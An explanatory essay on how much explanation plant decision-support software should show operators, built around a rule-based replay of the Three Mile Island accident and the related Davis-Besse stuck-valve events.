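# How much explanation decision-support systems should show plant operators

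## What does a decision-support system tell the operators of a plant?

A decision-support system is software that diagnoses a plant's condition or recommends actions to its operators, and leaves the action to them. These systems are usually used in nuclear power stations and chemical works, because a fault there can become dangerous within minutes and may show up on thousands of instruments. Many can also explain their advice, often with several explanations for one piece of advice, and designers disagree about how many to show an operator who has little time to read. One argument rests on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania.

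### The crew's work and what the software adds

Automatic controllers do most of the routine work in a nuclear plant. They hold pressures, levels and temperatures at values the operators choose, and a separate protection system shuts the reactor down ("trips" it) when a critical reading crosses a limit. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2015) explains why people still have a role between routine control and a shutdown. Automatic protection has to be conservative, and many faults leave time for a milder response if someone can identify the fault. Revenue lost during a shutdown can exceed $1 million a day, according to *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (Hanna, Trieu and colleagues, 2020).

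Operators have to diagnose faults in a plant that may have 10,000 sensors. *Advanced Information Systems Design* (O'Hara, Higgins and Kramer, 2000) divides the job into monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. In broad terms, when an alarm sounds or a trend line bends, the control room crew checks that the reading is real and not the product of a broken sensor, decides what has failed, and looks for the procedure that fits. Procedures for abnormal events are organised by symptom, and the operators have to recognise for themselves that the entry conditions hold. They then correct or isolate the fault, watch whether the symptoms go away, and return the plant to its previous state. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes chemical plant operators doing much the same, and they too must act before a protective system stops the process.

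A prototype at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, shows what software can add at each step. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2014) describe it in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*, which preceded a 2015 report of the same name. They built it around the system that manages the volume and chemistry of a reactor's cooling water. If that system leaks, the software compares several sets of sensor data and warns that the reactor is losing coolant, if possible before any alarm sounds. *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) explains that a small leak may not be apparent until it reaches a critical threshold, and that repair is usually simple when the crew has ample time. The display marks any suspect sensor in blue and counts down the time left before the loss forces a trip. It then gives the diagnosis in a single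 line, a 99.9% probability of a leak in a named loop of pipework, with a button that highlights the loop on a diagram. Another line names the procedure to enter and opens it on the screen, with live readings set into the steps.

The 99.9% illustrates a display and is no measure of accuracy, since the first version only simulated its connection to the diagnosis software.

### From expert systems to language models

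In October 1988, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a meeting in Vienna on expert systems, programs that apply a store of specialist knowledge, commonly written as if-then rules. The participants, whose conclusions are published in the IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), judged the technique mature enough to support operators but ruled out giving it a role superior to theirs. They also asked for an "explanation module" that would show all the rules the program had selected and the hypotheses it had verified. This request appears in a passage on testing, so the explanation is meant for a specialist looking for mistakes in the rules rather than a crew in an emergency. According to the foreword to the same volume, new displays had ended up overburdening operators with detail.

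Rules proved hard to maintain as the problems grew. By 1996, when specialists met again in Manchester, engineers were also trying neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, and fuzzy logic, which lets a rule work with imprecise terms such as "high". The IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998) describes both and reports that nobody had fully developed a reliable way to verify an expert system.

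Some later systems reason from an explicit model of the plant. PRO-AID, a tool from Argonne National Laboratory, uses conservation equations for mass, momentum and energy. Hanna and colleagues described their plant as facts and rules in answer set programming (ASP). This is a form of logic programming in which a solver computes the sets of conclusions that the facts and rules support. They preferred it to statistical learning partly because they regard learned models as black boxes.

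Language models were first added to these systems to answer operators' questions. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to PRO-AID so that operators could question a diagnosis in plain English. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an operator can type a question about whether it is safe to raise power, and the software attaches the current sensor readings before the model answers. Newer designs also use the model to plan. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, by Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), the model proposes recovery actions, and a separate validator checks them before any equipment moves. Vyas and Mercangöz tested such agents on a simulated chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios. Without intervention,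 the plant stopped in 18 of them. With three of the four language models tested, agents working under a validator cut the stops to between 5 and 8. These agents operate the simulated plant themselves, which goes beyond decision support, but the same proposals could be shown to an operator instead.

### Two things called an explanation

When the gauge on a water tank reads low, the tank may be leaking, or the tank may be fine and the gauge broken. Each is a candidate cause, meaning a fault or set of faults that would account for the instrument readings. The operator needs to know which it is, because adding water helps if the tank is leaking but may overfill it if the gauge is broken.

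Suppose the software recommends opening valve A and the operator asks why. The answer is a derivation, which is a chain of facts and rules that leads to the recommendation. The tank is below its minimum level, a tank below its minimum needs water, and valve A is on the supply line and is shut, so the operator should open valve A. The software may have a second derivation for the same recommendation, perhaps starting from a flow meter that reads zero instead of from the level gauge.

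A candidate cause is a claim about the plant, while a derivation records how the software reached a conclusion. The distinction matters when someone proposes to show "all the explanations", because a list of causes and a list of derivations can have quite different lengths, and a screen full of derivations may contain only one candidate cause.

An experiment by Dave and colleagues produced both a candidate cause and its derivation. Operators of a liquid-sodium test loop at Argonne added a false 10 °C to one temperature sensor's reading. PRO-AID checks equations that the readings must satisfy if everything is healthy, and about a minute later five of those checks failed. Of the faults in its model, only a failure of that sensor would produce exactly that pattern, so this was the candidate cause. GPT-4 then supplied the derivation by listing the five failed checks and the sensors behind them.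 When the researchers asked about alternatives, it ruled out seven other faults on the grounds that each would have left a different pattern.

Hanna and colleagues fed their system recorded data from Three Mile Island. For a point 1,201 seconds into the accident, it recommended opening a valve in a backup water line and gave two derivations. In both, the system used the low water level in a steam generator, 20 cm against a minimum of 30 cm, to infer that the valve was shut. One derivation traced the low level to a tripped condensate pump and the other to a tripped feedwater pump. Both pumps had tripped, so the two explanations were compatible, and they led to the same advice. But the crew had already opened the valve at 499 seconds, so the advice was out of date. Given time to study either derivation, an operator could have caught the error by noticing that the system had inferred, not measured,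 that the valve was shut.

### Three display policies

An exhaustive display presents every explanation the system can produce. Hanna and colleagues chose this policy for derivations, for a reason they drew from the accident. Even so, these explanations can never include an unmodelled failure, which is one that the system's model does not contain.

A preferred-only display ranks the explanations and shows only the top one or the first few. It may rank them by probability or by how important the designers think a component is. The Idaho prototype, with its one line about a leak, works this way. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a language model receives six possible states of a simulated chemical process, including a sticking cooling-water valve, and must return exactly one, without alternatives or any indication of uncertainty.

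Under the layered policy, the display gives a first answer at once and shows the alternatives and the evidence only when the operator asks. This is close to what US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff look for when they review a control room. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, last revised in 2020, recommend that when explanations are lengthy, the first should be brief, and users should be able to call up the rules, the knowledge base and the solutions behind it. They also recommend that the system show how certain its answer is and why, and alert the user when a problem is beyond its capabilities. The guidelines do not bind designers, since the NRC may accept a display that departs from its criteria. Much of what they would make available on request is derivation. They also do not specify how many candidate causes a "brief" first answer should name, which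 is a large part of the dispute.

### The reactor and the accident

Three Mile Island's Unit 2 was a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind. The core of such a reactor heats water in a closed circuit, the primary loop, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. In the steam generators, this water heats a separate secondary loop at lower pressure. The secondary water boils, and the steam drives a turbine and condenses. Condensate and feedwater pumps then return the water to the steam generators. If those pumps stop, auxiliary feedwater pumps take over, because the core still produces heat from radioactive decay after the reactor shuts down, at first about 6% of its former power. A tank called the pressuriser regulates the pressure of the primary loop with a heater and a water spray. If the pressure climbs too high, a pilot-operated relief valve on the pressuriser opens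 to lower it. A second valve in the same line, the block valve, can stop the flow if the relief valve sticks open. If the primary loop loses water, emergency injection pumps force more in at high pressure.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the reactor near full power, the condensate pumps stopped. Hanna and colleagues time the events to the second, starting at 4:00:36.

| Seconds | Clock time (a.m.) | Event |
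| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4:00:37 | Condensate pumps trip |
| 2 | 4:00:38 | Feedwater pumps and turbine trip; auxiliary feedwater pumps start |
| 7 | 4:00:43 | Relief valve opens |
| 11 | 4:00:47 | Reactor trips; primary pressure begins to fall; relief valve stays open |
| 122 | 4:02:38 | Emergency injection starts |
| 279 | 4:05:15 | Operators throttle emergency injection |
| 499–500 | 4:08:55 | Operators open the auxiliary feedwater valves |
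| 4,402 | 5:13:58 | Primary pumps stop in one of the two loops |
| 6,036 | 5:41:12 | Primary pumps stop in the other loop |
| 8,521 | 6:22:37 | Operators close the block valve |

The auxiliary pumps started on time, but valves in both of their lines were closed, so no auxiliary feedwater reached the steam generators for the first eight minutes. Heat built up in the primary loop, and the relief valve opened when the pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch. The reactor tripped four seconds later and the pressure dropped. It soon fell below the point at which the relief valve should have closed, but the valve stayed open and primary water kept escaping through it.

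Falling pressure started the emergency injection pumps automatically at 122 seconds. By then the water level in the pressuriser was rising, although the loop as a whole was losing water, and it kept rising after the operators cut back the injection at 279 seconds. The pressure fell so far that water in the core turned to steam, a condition for which this type of reactor is not designed. Flow from the primary pumps dwindled until the pumps stopped. The relief valve had been open for almost two hours and 22 minutes when the block valve closed. The operators turned the injection pumps back on and refilled the loop, but part of the core had melted.

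## Why would a designer show operators every explanation?

The crew at Three Mile Island took almost two hours and 22 minutes to close the block valve. Hanna and colleagues wanted to know what a decision-support system would have advised in that time, so they wrote a logical description of the reactor and fed it data recorded during the accident. They base their case for showing operators every explanation on this exercise.

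Hanna, Son and Dinh had already tried the method on simpler faults, such as pump failures and stuck valves in the secondary loop, in work that includes *An Artificial Intelligence-Guided Decision Support System for the Nuclear Power Plant Management* (2019). Their motive, given in *AI-Guided Reasoning-Based Operator Support System for the Nuclear Power Plant Management* (2021), is that a nuclear plant is so complex that engineers can hardly plan for every failure and remedy. Software that reasons from general rules might cope with combinations that nobody had planned for.

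### A reactor written as rules

Hanna and colleagues wrote their description of the reactor in answer set programming, in which the order of the rules makes no difference. Trieu, Son and colleagues (2021), in *Generating explanations for answer set programming applications*, give the general form of a rule:

```
c ← a1, ..., am, not b1, ..., not bn
```

Each letter stands for a statement about the plant. The rule means that c holds if all the a's hold and there is no reason to believe any of the b's. A fact is a rule with nothing to the right of the arrow. "Not" is weaker here than in ordinary logic because it requires only that nothing supports the statement, not proof that it is false. This lets a program reach conclusions from incomplete information and drop them when more arrives.

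Hanna, Son and Dinh (2020), in *Benchmarking an AI-Guided Reasoning-Based Operator Support System on the Three Mile Island*, a companion paper on the same accident, describe their rules in words. By one rule, the relief valve counts as stuck open if it has opened and the pressure has kept falling past the point at which the valve should have closed. By another, the operators should close the block valve if the relief valve is stuck open. In simplified notation:

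```
stuck_open(relief_valve) ← opened(relief_valve), falling(pressure),
                           below_closing_point(pressure)

recommend(close, block_valve) ← stuck_open(relief_valve),
                                not closed(block_valve)
```

The condition with "not" is missing from their version and appears here only to show how negation works.

The solver looks for an answer set, a collection containing every statement the program supports and no others. To test a proposed collection, it removes every rule that has a condition "not b" where b is in the collection, deletes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules, and derives everything that follows from the rules that are left. If the result is the same collection, that collection is an answer set.

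Suppose the relief valve has opened, the pressure is falling, and the pressure is below the closing point. A proposed collection contains these three facts, the statement that the relief valve is stuck, and the recommendation to close the block valve. It does not contain "block valve closed", so the recommendation rule stays but loses its "not" condition. The facts then imply that the relief valve is stuck, which in turn implies the recommendation, so the result matches the proposed collection. A collection that also contained "block valve closed" would fail the test, because no fact or rule produces that statement.

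Some programs have more than one answer set, so a programmer can represent competing possible causes with one answer set for each. For the water tank with the low gauge reading, the program could have two rules: the tank is leaking if there is no reason to think the gauge is broken, and the gauge is broken if there is no reason to think the tank is leaking. One answer set then contains the leak, and the other contains the broken gauge.

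A derivation stays inside a single answer set, which is one account of what is wrong with the plant. Trieu and colleagues draw a derivation as an explanation graph, which links a conclusion to the conditions of a rule that supports it, links those conditions to their own support, and so on down to facts or assumptions. A statement can have several graphs if different rules support it. Software that lists every graph for a conclusion therefore lists every way to derive it within that one account.

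### Replaying the accident

The program received 16 variables, which Hanna and colleagues list in their benchmarking paper: the pressure in the primary loop, the power of the reactor and the turbine, the water level in each steam generator, two coolant temperatures, and the flow through the pumps. Seven came from measurements during the accident, and the others were on-or-off values. A script passed the values to the solver once for each of the 8,521 seconds before the block valve closed. It also passed on eight actions that the operators or the automatic systems had attempted.

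The program contained about 146,000 facts and 20 rules. Sixteen variables read once a second for 8,521 seconds give about 136,000 readings, which would account for most of the facts. All the engineering knowledge was in the rules and in a description of the plant's components and how they connect.

The program uses the readings to determine whether an attempted action succeeded. It counts a pump as tripped when the pump's flow drops to zero, whether or not anyone reported a trip. This was important for the relief valve. A signal to close it went out at 11 seconds, and a light in the control room showed only that the signal had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut. The program's inputs did not include the light, but they did include the pressure, which kept falling.

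At two seconds, the system inferred that the steam generators were short of water and recommended opening the auxiliary feedwater valves, which the crew did more than eight minutes later. At 16 seconds, it inferred that the relief valve was stuck open and recommended closing the block valve, 8,505 seconds before the crew did so. The benchmarking output for 2,000 seconds also includes a recommendation to start the high-pressure injection pumps, which the crew had throttled at 279 seconds.

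Computing time was only a minor obstacle. Hanna and colleagues needed 30 minutes of computing for the 142 minutes of accident data. The run in the benchmarking paper took 96 minutes on a machine with four processors, which was still faster than the accident itself. The first explanations took up to five seconds to appear. New readings arrived every second, but an operator would need much longer than five seconds to read the explanations.

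The striking lead times came from rules written by people who knew how the accident had ended, and who included a rule specifically for the relief valve. Their 16 variables leave out the water level in the pressuriser, whose rise persuaded the operators to cut back the injection, so the program never had to deal with the most misleading reading in the control room. A second rule for detecting the stuck valve uses the temperature of the tank that collects the escaping water. That temperature is not among the 16 variables either, so the diagnosis at 16 seconds seems to have depended on pressure alone. Pressure can also fall after an ordinary reactor trip, because the core suddenly produces much less heat. Replaying one accident in which the valve really had stuck cannot show how often the same rule would raise a false alarm.

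The benchmarking paper acknowledges some of the limits. Sixteen variables are few compared with the hundreds of indicators in a real plant, and it is hard to verify that a set of rules is complete.

### The argument for showing everything

Hanna and colleagues could have ranked the derivations of each recommendation and shown the best. In a footnote they explain why they chose to show them all, and the reasoning can be set out in four steps:

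1. A rule for preferring some explanations over others will favour the components that people think important.
2. Before the accident, nobody would have thought of the relief valve sticking open.
3. A system that showed only preferred explanations would therefore have hidden the one that involved the valve.
4. So the system should show every explanation.

The second step is a historical claim that readers can check against the accident record. But the argument could hold without the valve example, as long as some dangerous failure, in some plant, will involve a component that the designers ranked low.

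A stronger version of the argument is that filters tend to hide the rarest faults. Suppose that three faults produce identical readings, and that out of every 100 times those readings appear, the cause is fault A 90 times, fault B nine times and fault C once. A display that names only the most probable cause will be right 90 times, but it will be wrong every time the cause is B or C. If several faults fit the readings equally well and a filter keeps only the most probable ones, every fault it hides is at least as rare as every fault it shows. A designer can therefore report a high overall success rate for a filter that misses every occurrence of the rarest fault.

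Crews most need help with faults that engineers did not expect. Instructors drill them on the expected faults, and the procedures cover much the same ones, so an experienced operator may well recognise such a fault without any software. If designers rank components by the same expectations, the display will leave out the same failures that the training left out. Engineers see this problem in hardware too, where two backup pumps on one power supply are little better than a single pump because they fail together.

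The ranking is also likely to be at its worst near the bottom. Engineers can count how often a common fault occurs, but a fault that has happened once, or never, gives them almost nothing to count. Whoever sets the cut-off may be choosing between faults whose order is mostly guesswork. And the two kinds of mistake differ greatly in cost, since an unnecessary line on a screen takes a few seconds to read and a missing one could lead to a damaged core. (The seconds do add up when the list is long.)

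This worry also applies to newer software. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, observe that most research on AI diagnosis for nuclear plants still aims to have the model pick a single result from a predefined set of events. They add that such models may behave unpredictably in situations their training data did not cover.

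### What a filter could have hidden

The argument for showing every explanation is about candidate causes, and in particular the risk that nobody in the control room learns that the valve is stuck. The explanation module, however, lists derivations of a conclusion that the program has already reached. The stuck valve was one of those conclusions, and it appeared in the diagnosis at 16 seconds, before anyone could have asked for an explanation.

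In the benchmarking paper, the only rule for closing the block valve requires that the relief valve be stuck open. The program can establish this from the pressure or from the temperature of the collecting tank, so with suitable data the recommendation could have two derivations. Both include the stuck valve, so a display that showed only the preferred derivation would still have shown the operator that the relief valve was stuck, whatever ranking it used.

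Filtering the conclusions, however, would have been risky. At 16 seconds the program had inferred three conditions that no instrument measured directly. Each of the two secondary loops was short of water, and the relief valve was stuck. By 30 seconds it was recommending that the operators open both auxiliary feedwater valves, close the block valve, and close the relief valve, though the last would not work if the valve was stuck. A designer who considered feedwater more important than a relief valve might have set the display to show only the feedwater items, and the crew would then have missed the stuck valve, which they most needed to know about. Hanna and colleagues are right about that display, but a display can show all three conditions and all four recommendations in seven lines, without any of the derivations.

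The argument is a good reason to show every diagnosis the system reaches, at least while there are only a few. It would also be a reason to show every derivation if one named a cause that the others left out, as happened in the example from 1,201 seconds. Each derivation there named a different tripped pump, so an operator who saw only one derivation would have missed the other pump. That would have mattered little, because the program's list of inferred events already contained both trips.

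Listing derivations would not have shown rival causes either. A broken pipe in the primary loop can also make the pressure fall. The published rules derive a shortage of feedwater, a stuck relief valve and steam in the coolant, but include nothing about broken pipes, so no display policy could have revealed one. Even if the programmers had included a break as an alternative to the stuck valve, it would have been in a different answer set, so an operator could have read every derivation of the stuck valve without seeing it.

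The claim that nobody would have thought of the valve has another problem. If it were literally true, nobody would have written a rule for the valve, and an exhaustive display would have omitted it just as a filtered one would. The argument works only for failures that are in the model but ranked low. The number of such failures depends on how engineers build the model. A general rule that any valve may stick would apply to every valve in the plant, including many that no engineer had considered individually, and a ranking by importance would probably put most of them near the bottom. The case for showing everything is strongest with this kind of model, which would also produce the longest lists.

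### Two derivations of doubtful advice

The benchmarking paper gives another reason for explanations, unrelated to rare failures. An operator who can see how the system reached its advice can check the reasoning and decide whether to trust the advice. This is a reason to show derivations in particular, and the feedwater example from 1,201 seconds is a fair test of it. Hanna and colleagues print no derivation for the relief valve, so the feedwater example is the best available evidence of what an operator would have had to read.

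The companion paper suggests a possible reason the program recommended opening a valve that the crew had already opened. To keep the search small, the program described there discards readings and attempted actions after a minute but keeps everything it has inferred. None of the 16 variables gives the valve's position, so the operators' action at 499 seconds was the only direct evidence that anyone had opened it, and the program discarded that evidence about a minute later. It still had the pump trips, which it had inferred from the readings in the first two seconds. From a tripped pump and a low water level, the program can infer a shortage of water, which is enough for it to recommend opening the valve. Something similar may have happened later, since the benchmarking output for 6,000 seconds again includes advice to open the feedwater valve in one loop.

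The advice had some basis, because the water in the steam generator was still below its minimum level and a valve can stay shut after an operator tries to open it. A program that counts an action as done only when the readings show its effect will keep recommending the action while the level stays low. The problem with the relief valve was found in a similar way, when an attempt to close it had no effect on the pressure. But an operator who had opened the feedwater valve 12 minutes earlier would need to know whether the system had new evidence that the valve was shut or had just lost its record of the action.

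One derivation is enough to raise that question, because it shows that the system inferred the valve's position from the water level. The second derivation adds nothing to the check, since it only names a different pump. Two derivations support a conclusion better than one to the extent that they could fail separately. Suppose an inference of this kind has a 20% chance of being wrong. Two derivations that relied on independent inferences would both be wrong only 4% of the time. If they share the inference, both are wrong at least 20% of the time, the same as for a single derivation.

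An operator in a hurry might not notice the overlap. Two reasons look like more support than one, so here they could make outdated advice more persuasive. The number of reasons also depends on how the programmers happened to write the rules. Their rule for a water shortage applies when any one pump in the secondary loop has tripped, so each tripped pump can generate its own derivation, and a third trip would have produced a third "reason" to open the same valve. A single derivation, with a note that the crew had opened the valve at 499 seconds, would probably have been more useful.

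### The designers' own reservations

Hanna and colleagues do not insist on showing every explanation. They let users choose how many they want, accept that a later version could present fewer, and would have the system produce explanations only on request. This makes the design partly layered, because the diagnosis and recommendations are always visible but the derivations appear only when an operator asks for them. An operator who does ask gets all of them.

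Cho and Lee's display always shows the top diagnosis, in a yellow panel, and an operator who selects it sees the other candidate causes with a confidence level for each. If the software ranked a stuck valve second, the operator would have to open the list to find it. Hanna and colleagues' system would show the stuck valve from the start and hide only the reasoning. By the logic of the footnote, which is about causes that nobody thinks to look for, Hanna and colleagues' arrangement is safer, because an operator may not open a list of alternatives if the first answer seems right.

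No operators took part in the study. The replay shows what the program would have recommended and when, but Hanna and colleagues did not test whether a crew would have believed the program while a panel light suggested that the valve had closed. They also did not compare operators who saw one derivation with operators who saw them all.

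## Could the operators at Three Mile Island have anticipated the stuck valve?

Unit 2 had an emergency procedure for a relief valve that sticks open, so someone had considered the failure before the accident. Hanna and colleagues' claim that nobody would have thought of it is therefore false if taken literally.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) judged that the procedures for such an event were confusing and could lead operators to do the wrong thing. It found that the procedure for the stuck valve did not state that the plant would have a loss-of-coolant accident, a leak from the primary loop, unless someone closed the block valve. An operator who read it could have taken the stuck valve for a minor equipment fault.

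### The same failure 18 months earlier

On 24 September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A false signal closed a feedwater valve and cut off the water to one steam generator, so the primary loop heated up. According to the NRC's record, the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stayed open. The operator tripped the reactor, and within six minutes the water in the primary loop had reached its boiling point. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to an NRC notice. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressuriser rose to its maximum, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they trusted the level.

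Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor. The introduction to his *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes the first 20 minutes as virtually identical to those at Three Mile Island, for both the plant and the crew. Then he realised what was wrong. The President's Commission reported that the block valve was closed about 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck, while the NRC's record gives about 25. The plant was not seriously damaged, but its reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so it had roughly a tenth as much residual heat to remove as Unit 2 had in 1979.

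Derivan's crew had no diagnostic software, but they thought of the valve after about 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island, about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of what the primary loop held, escaped in the first 100 minutes. An equally quick crew there would have kept most of that water.

Unit 2 had also had trouble with its own relief valve on 29 March 1978, 364 days before the accident. A blown fuse and a faulty control module interrupted an electrical supply in the plant, and the NRC classed the result as a relief valve stuck open. The event showed what an open valve looked like from that control room, but not that the valve could jam mechanically, because the cause was electrical.

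The wider failure history is harder to use because only failures before 1979 bear on what people could have known, and the two NRC accounts discussed here don't separate those from later ones. NRC staff who reviewed these valves in 1986 knew of several that had stuck open, from causes including broken linkages, corrosion and foreign material. The NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability* (a PORV is a pilot-operated relief valve) also mentions a number of occasions when valves stuck open.

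### Who had given a warning

Engineers in three organisations had seen the danger more than a year before the accident. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox studied the Davis-Besse event and wrote in an internal memorandum that, if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make mistakes in an event of this type. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, analysed how the pressuriser level could rise while the pressure fell, and both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC received his analysis. The President's Commission found that none of these warnings led anyone to notify the utilities that ran the plants.

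All three had foreseen a stuck valve. They also worried that operators would respond wrongly when the water level and the pressure moved in opposite directions, which is the mistake the crew at Three Mile Island made.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1974, which the US Atomic Energy Commission had ordered, also estimated how often small leaks would occur. It found that leaks about the size of the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely than the rupture of a large coolant pipe and could have the same consequences. By 1979 American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The President's Commission concluded that the industry should have expected an accident like this one within that time.

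That may be a little strong. If small leaks happen f times per reactor-year, 400 reactor-years should produce 400f of them, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−400f). Staff at the NRC give the study's range for small leaks as between one in 100 and one in 10,000 per reactor-year:

| Small leaks per reactor-year | Expected number in 400 reactor-years | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
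| 1 in 100 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 4% |

A leak damages a core only if something else also goes wrong. Based on the study's estimates, a small leak was entirely foreseeable, but it was likely by 1979 only in the upper part of the estimated range.

The NRC made little use of the study. Its reviewers focused on the sudden rupture of a huge pipe, and according to the President's Commission, people in the industry believed that a plant able to survive this had nothing to fear from "less important" accidents. But large ruptures happen so fast that automatic equipment has to handle them, while small leaks develop slowly and their outcome depends on what the operators do.

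Experts ranked failures by how serious they looked, so the leak that mattered got little attention. This is the best support in the record for Hanna and colleagues' distrust of ranking. But on the study's figures, a ranking by probability would have put a leak the size of an open relief valve above a ruptured pipe. The history is therefore strong evidence against ranking causes by apparent importance, but much weaker evidence against ranking them by frequency.

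### Why the crew believed the valve had shut

The light on the control panel showed only the command to close, so it looked the same whether the valve closed or stuck open. Suppose a relief valve sticks once in every 50 times it opens. The light gives the same indication all 50 times, so after looking at it, an operator should still put the chance of a stuck valve at one in 50. The crew took the light as proof that the valve had closed and, in effect, put the chance at zero.

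A list of candidate causes might not have corrected the operators' belief that the valve was closed. An operator who read "relief valve stuck open" could have checked the indicator light and ruled out the valve. The entry would have needed a note that the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. A derivation could have partly served the same purpose, because it would have pointed to the falling pressure.

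Another clue was that the pipe carrying discharge away from the relief valve was hot, as it would be if steam were still passing through. But the operators attributed the heat to a known leak that already kept the pipe warm. The valve had also opened normally a few moments before, which would have heated the pipe anyway. Because the crew had an explanation that fitted the reading, they had no reason to look for another. A display that listed the stuck valve beside the known leak would probably have helped, because they could then have closed the block valve and watched whether the pressure recovered.

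The operators' most damaging mistake was cutting the emergency injection of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 when the level in the pressuriser rose. The pressuriser can regulate the loop's pressure only while it holds a cushion of steam above the water, so operators try to keep it from filling completely, which they call "going solid". The President's Commission found that the crew cut the injection because they had been conditioned to keep the pressuriser at its specified level. If they had left the injection alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open.

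The relief valve is at the top of the pressuriser, so the escaping steam drew water up from the rest of the loop and raised the level. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed still more water into the pressuriser. The gauge was correct, but a high level no longer meant that the loop was full.

Diagnostic software would have helped only if its programmers had understood that a leak through the stuck valve could raise the water level in the pressuriser. If a programmer in 1978 had written the natural rule that a leak lowers the level, the program would have seen a rising level and ruled out a leak, as the crew did. Even its fullest list of possible causes would then have omitted the stuck valve. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had worked out the correct relationship, but his analysis never reached the utilities, so it might not have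 reached a programmer either.

The emergency procedure needed to tell operators what a stuck valve would do to the reactor. A list of causes would not have fixed it, because naming the fault does not explain its effects. A single recommendation to close the block valve, with the reason, would have been enough.

### A direct sign, and an operator who did not look at it

After the accident, pressurised-water reactors acquired a better indicator, an acoustic monitor on the pipe downstream of the relief valve. It detects the noise of fluid rushing through, so it can distinguish an open valve from a closed one whatever signal the valve has received. With a working monitor, operators no longer have to infer a stuck valve from the pressure. But engineers fit such a sensor only after they have identified a failure as worth watching for, so a valve that nobody has worried about won't have one.

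An incident at Davis-Besse on 9 June 1985 tested the remedy. The reactor was at 90% power when a main feedwater pump stopped, and within ten minutes the plant had lost every source of feedwater. Both steam generators boiled almost dry and the primary loop heated up. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reports that the operator in charge of the primary loop had gone behind the control panels to reset equipment. He thought he was gone for 20 to 30 seconds, but it was about two minutes, and the relief valve opened and closed twice while he was away.

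At 1:51:18 a.m., after his return, the valve opened a third time and did not fully close. The indicator in front of him showed that it had received the signal to close. The acoustic monitor was working, but he did not look at it. Its light, as the NRC's later review notes, was on a wall several feet from his panel. A screen summarising the plant's safety readings, another reform that followed Three Mile Island, was out of service. He looked at the level in the pressuriser, which seemed steady, and concluded from his simulator training that the valve had shut. (The later review has him looking at the pressure, which is harder to believe because the pressure was falling fast.)

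The operator thought of two causes for the falling pressure. The pressuriser's water spray was fully open, and feedwater had just begun to reach a steam generator again. Later analysis showed that neither was the main cause. But 24 seconds after the relief valve stuck, he began to close the block valve as a precaution, and a second later the spray valve was shut too. About two minutes after that, he reopened the block valve so that the relief valve would be available, and by then the relief valve had closed by itself.

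The operator at Davis-Besse misjudged the valve much as the Three Mile Island crew did in 1979, even though he had a better instrument, but his mistake did little harm. NRC staff attributed his precaution to training after Three Mile Island, which had made operators alert to this valve. They decided against requiring the block valve to close automatically, partly because a false signal could shut it when the plant needed the relief valve open. This was a concern at Davis-Besse because, if the feedwater had not come back, the remaining way to cool the core would have been to pump water into the primary loop and let it out through the relief valve.

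A list of three possible causes would have helped this operator, who had thought of two of them but not the stuck valve. Hanna and colleagues' rule for a stuck valve would probably have identified it. But the open spray and the returning feedwater were also lowering the pressure, so the rule might have given the same result even if the valve had closed properly. A display that showed only that diagnosis would have been correct here, but it would not have distinguished the stuck valve from the other two causes.

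### What "could not anticipate" can mean

The claim that the operators could not have anticipated the stuck valve can mean that nobody could have foreseen it, that this crew was not prepared for it, or that a crew under stress may not think of it. Each meaning has different consequences for display design.

The record contradicts the claim that nobody could have foreseen the stuck valve. Hindsight does make the evidence look clearer than it was at the time. Investigators who search a company's files after an accident will find the memorandum that predicted it, but they seldom count the memoranda about accidents that never happened. Without that count, it is hard to know how much the three warnings should have stood out in 1978. The Davis-Besse event, however, had actually happened. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated it, and it had nearly every feature of the later accident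 except the high power.

The crew have a stronger case that the stuck valve was obvious only in hindsight. They had the misleading light, more than 100 alarms and a procedure that left out the danger, and nobody had sent them the lessons of Davis-Besse. Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but did not accept this as the fundamental cause. It called their training "greatly deficient" and found that even senior operators lacked the understanding to deal with the accident. There is therefore strong evidence that the crew was unprepared. The stuck valve was an unanticipated failure for them, although people elsewhere had anticipated it in some detail.

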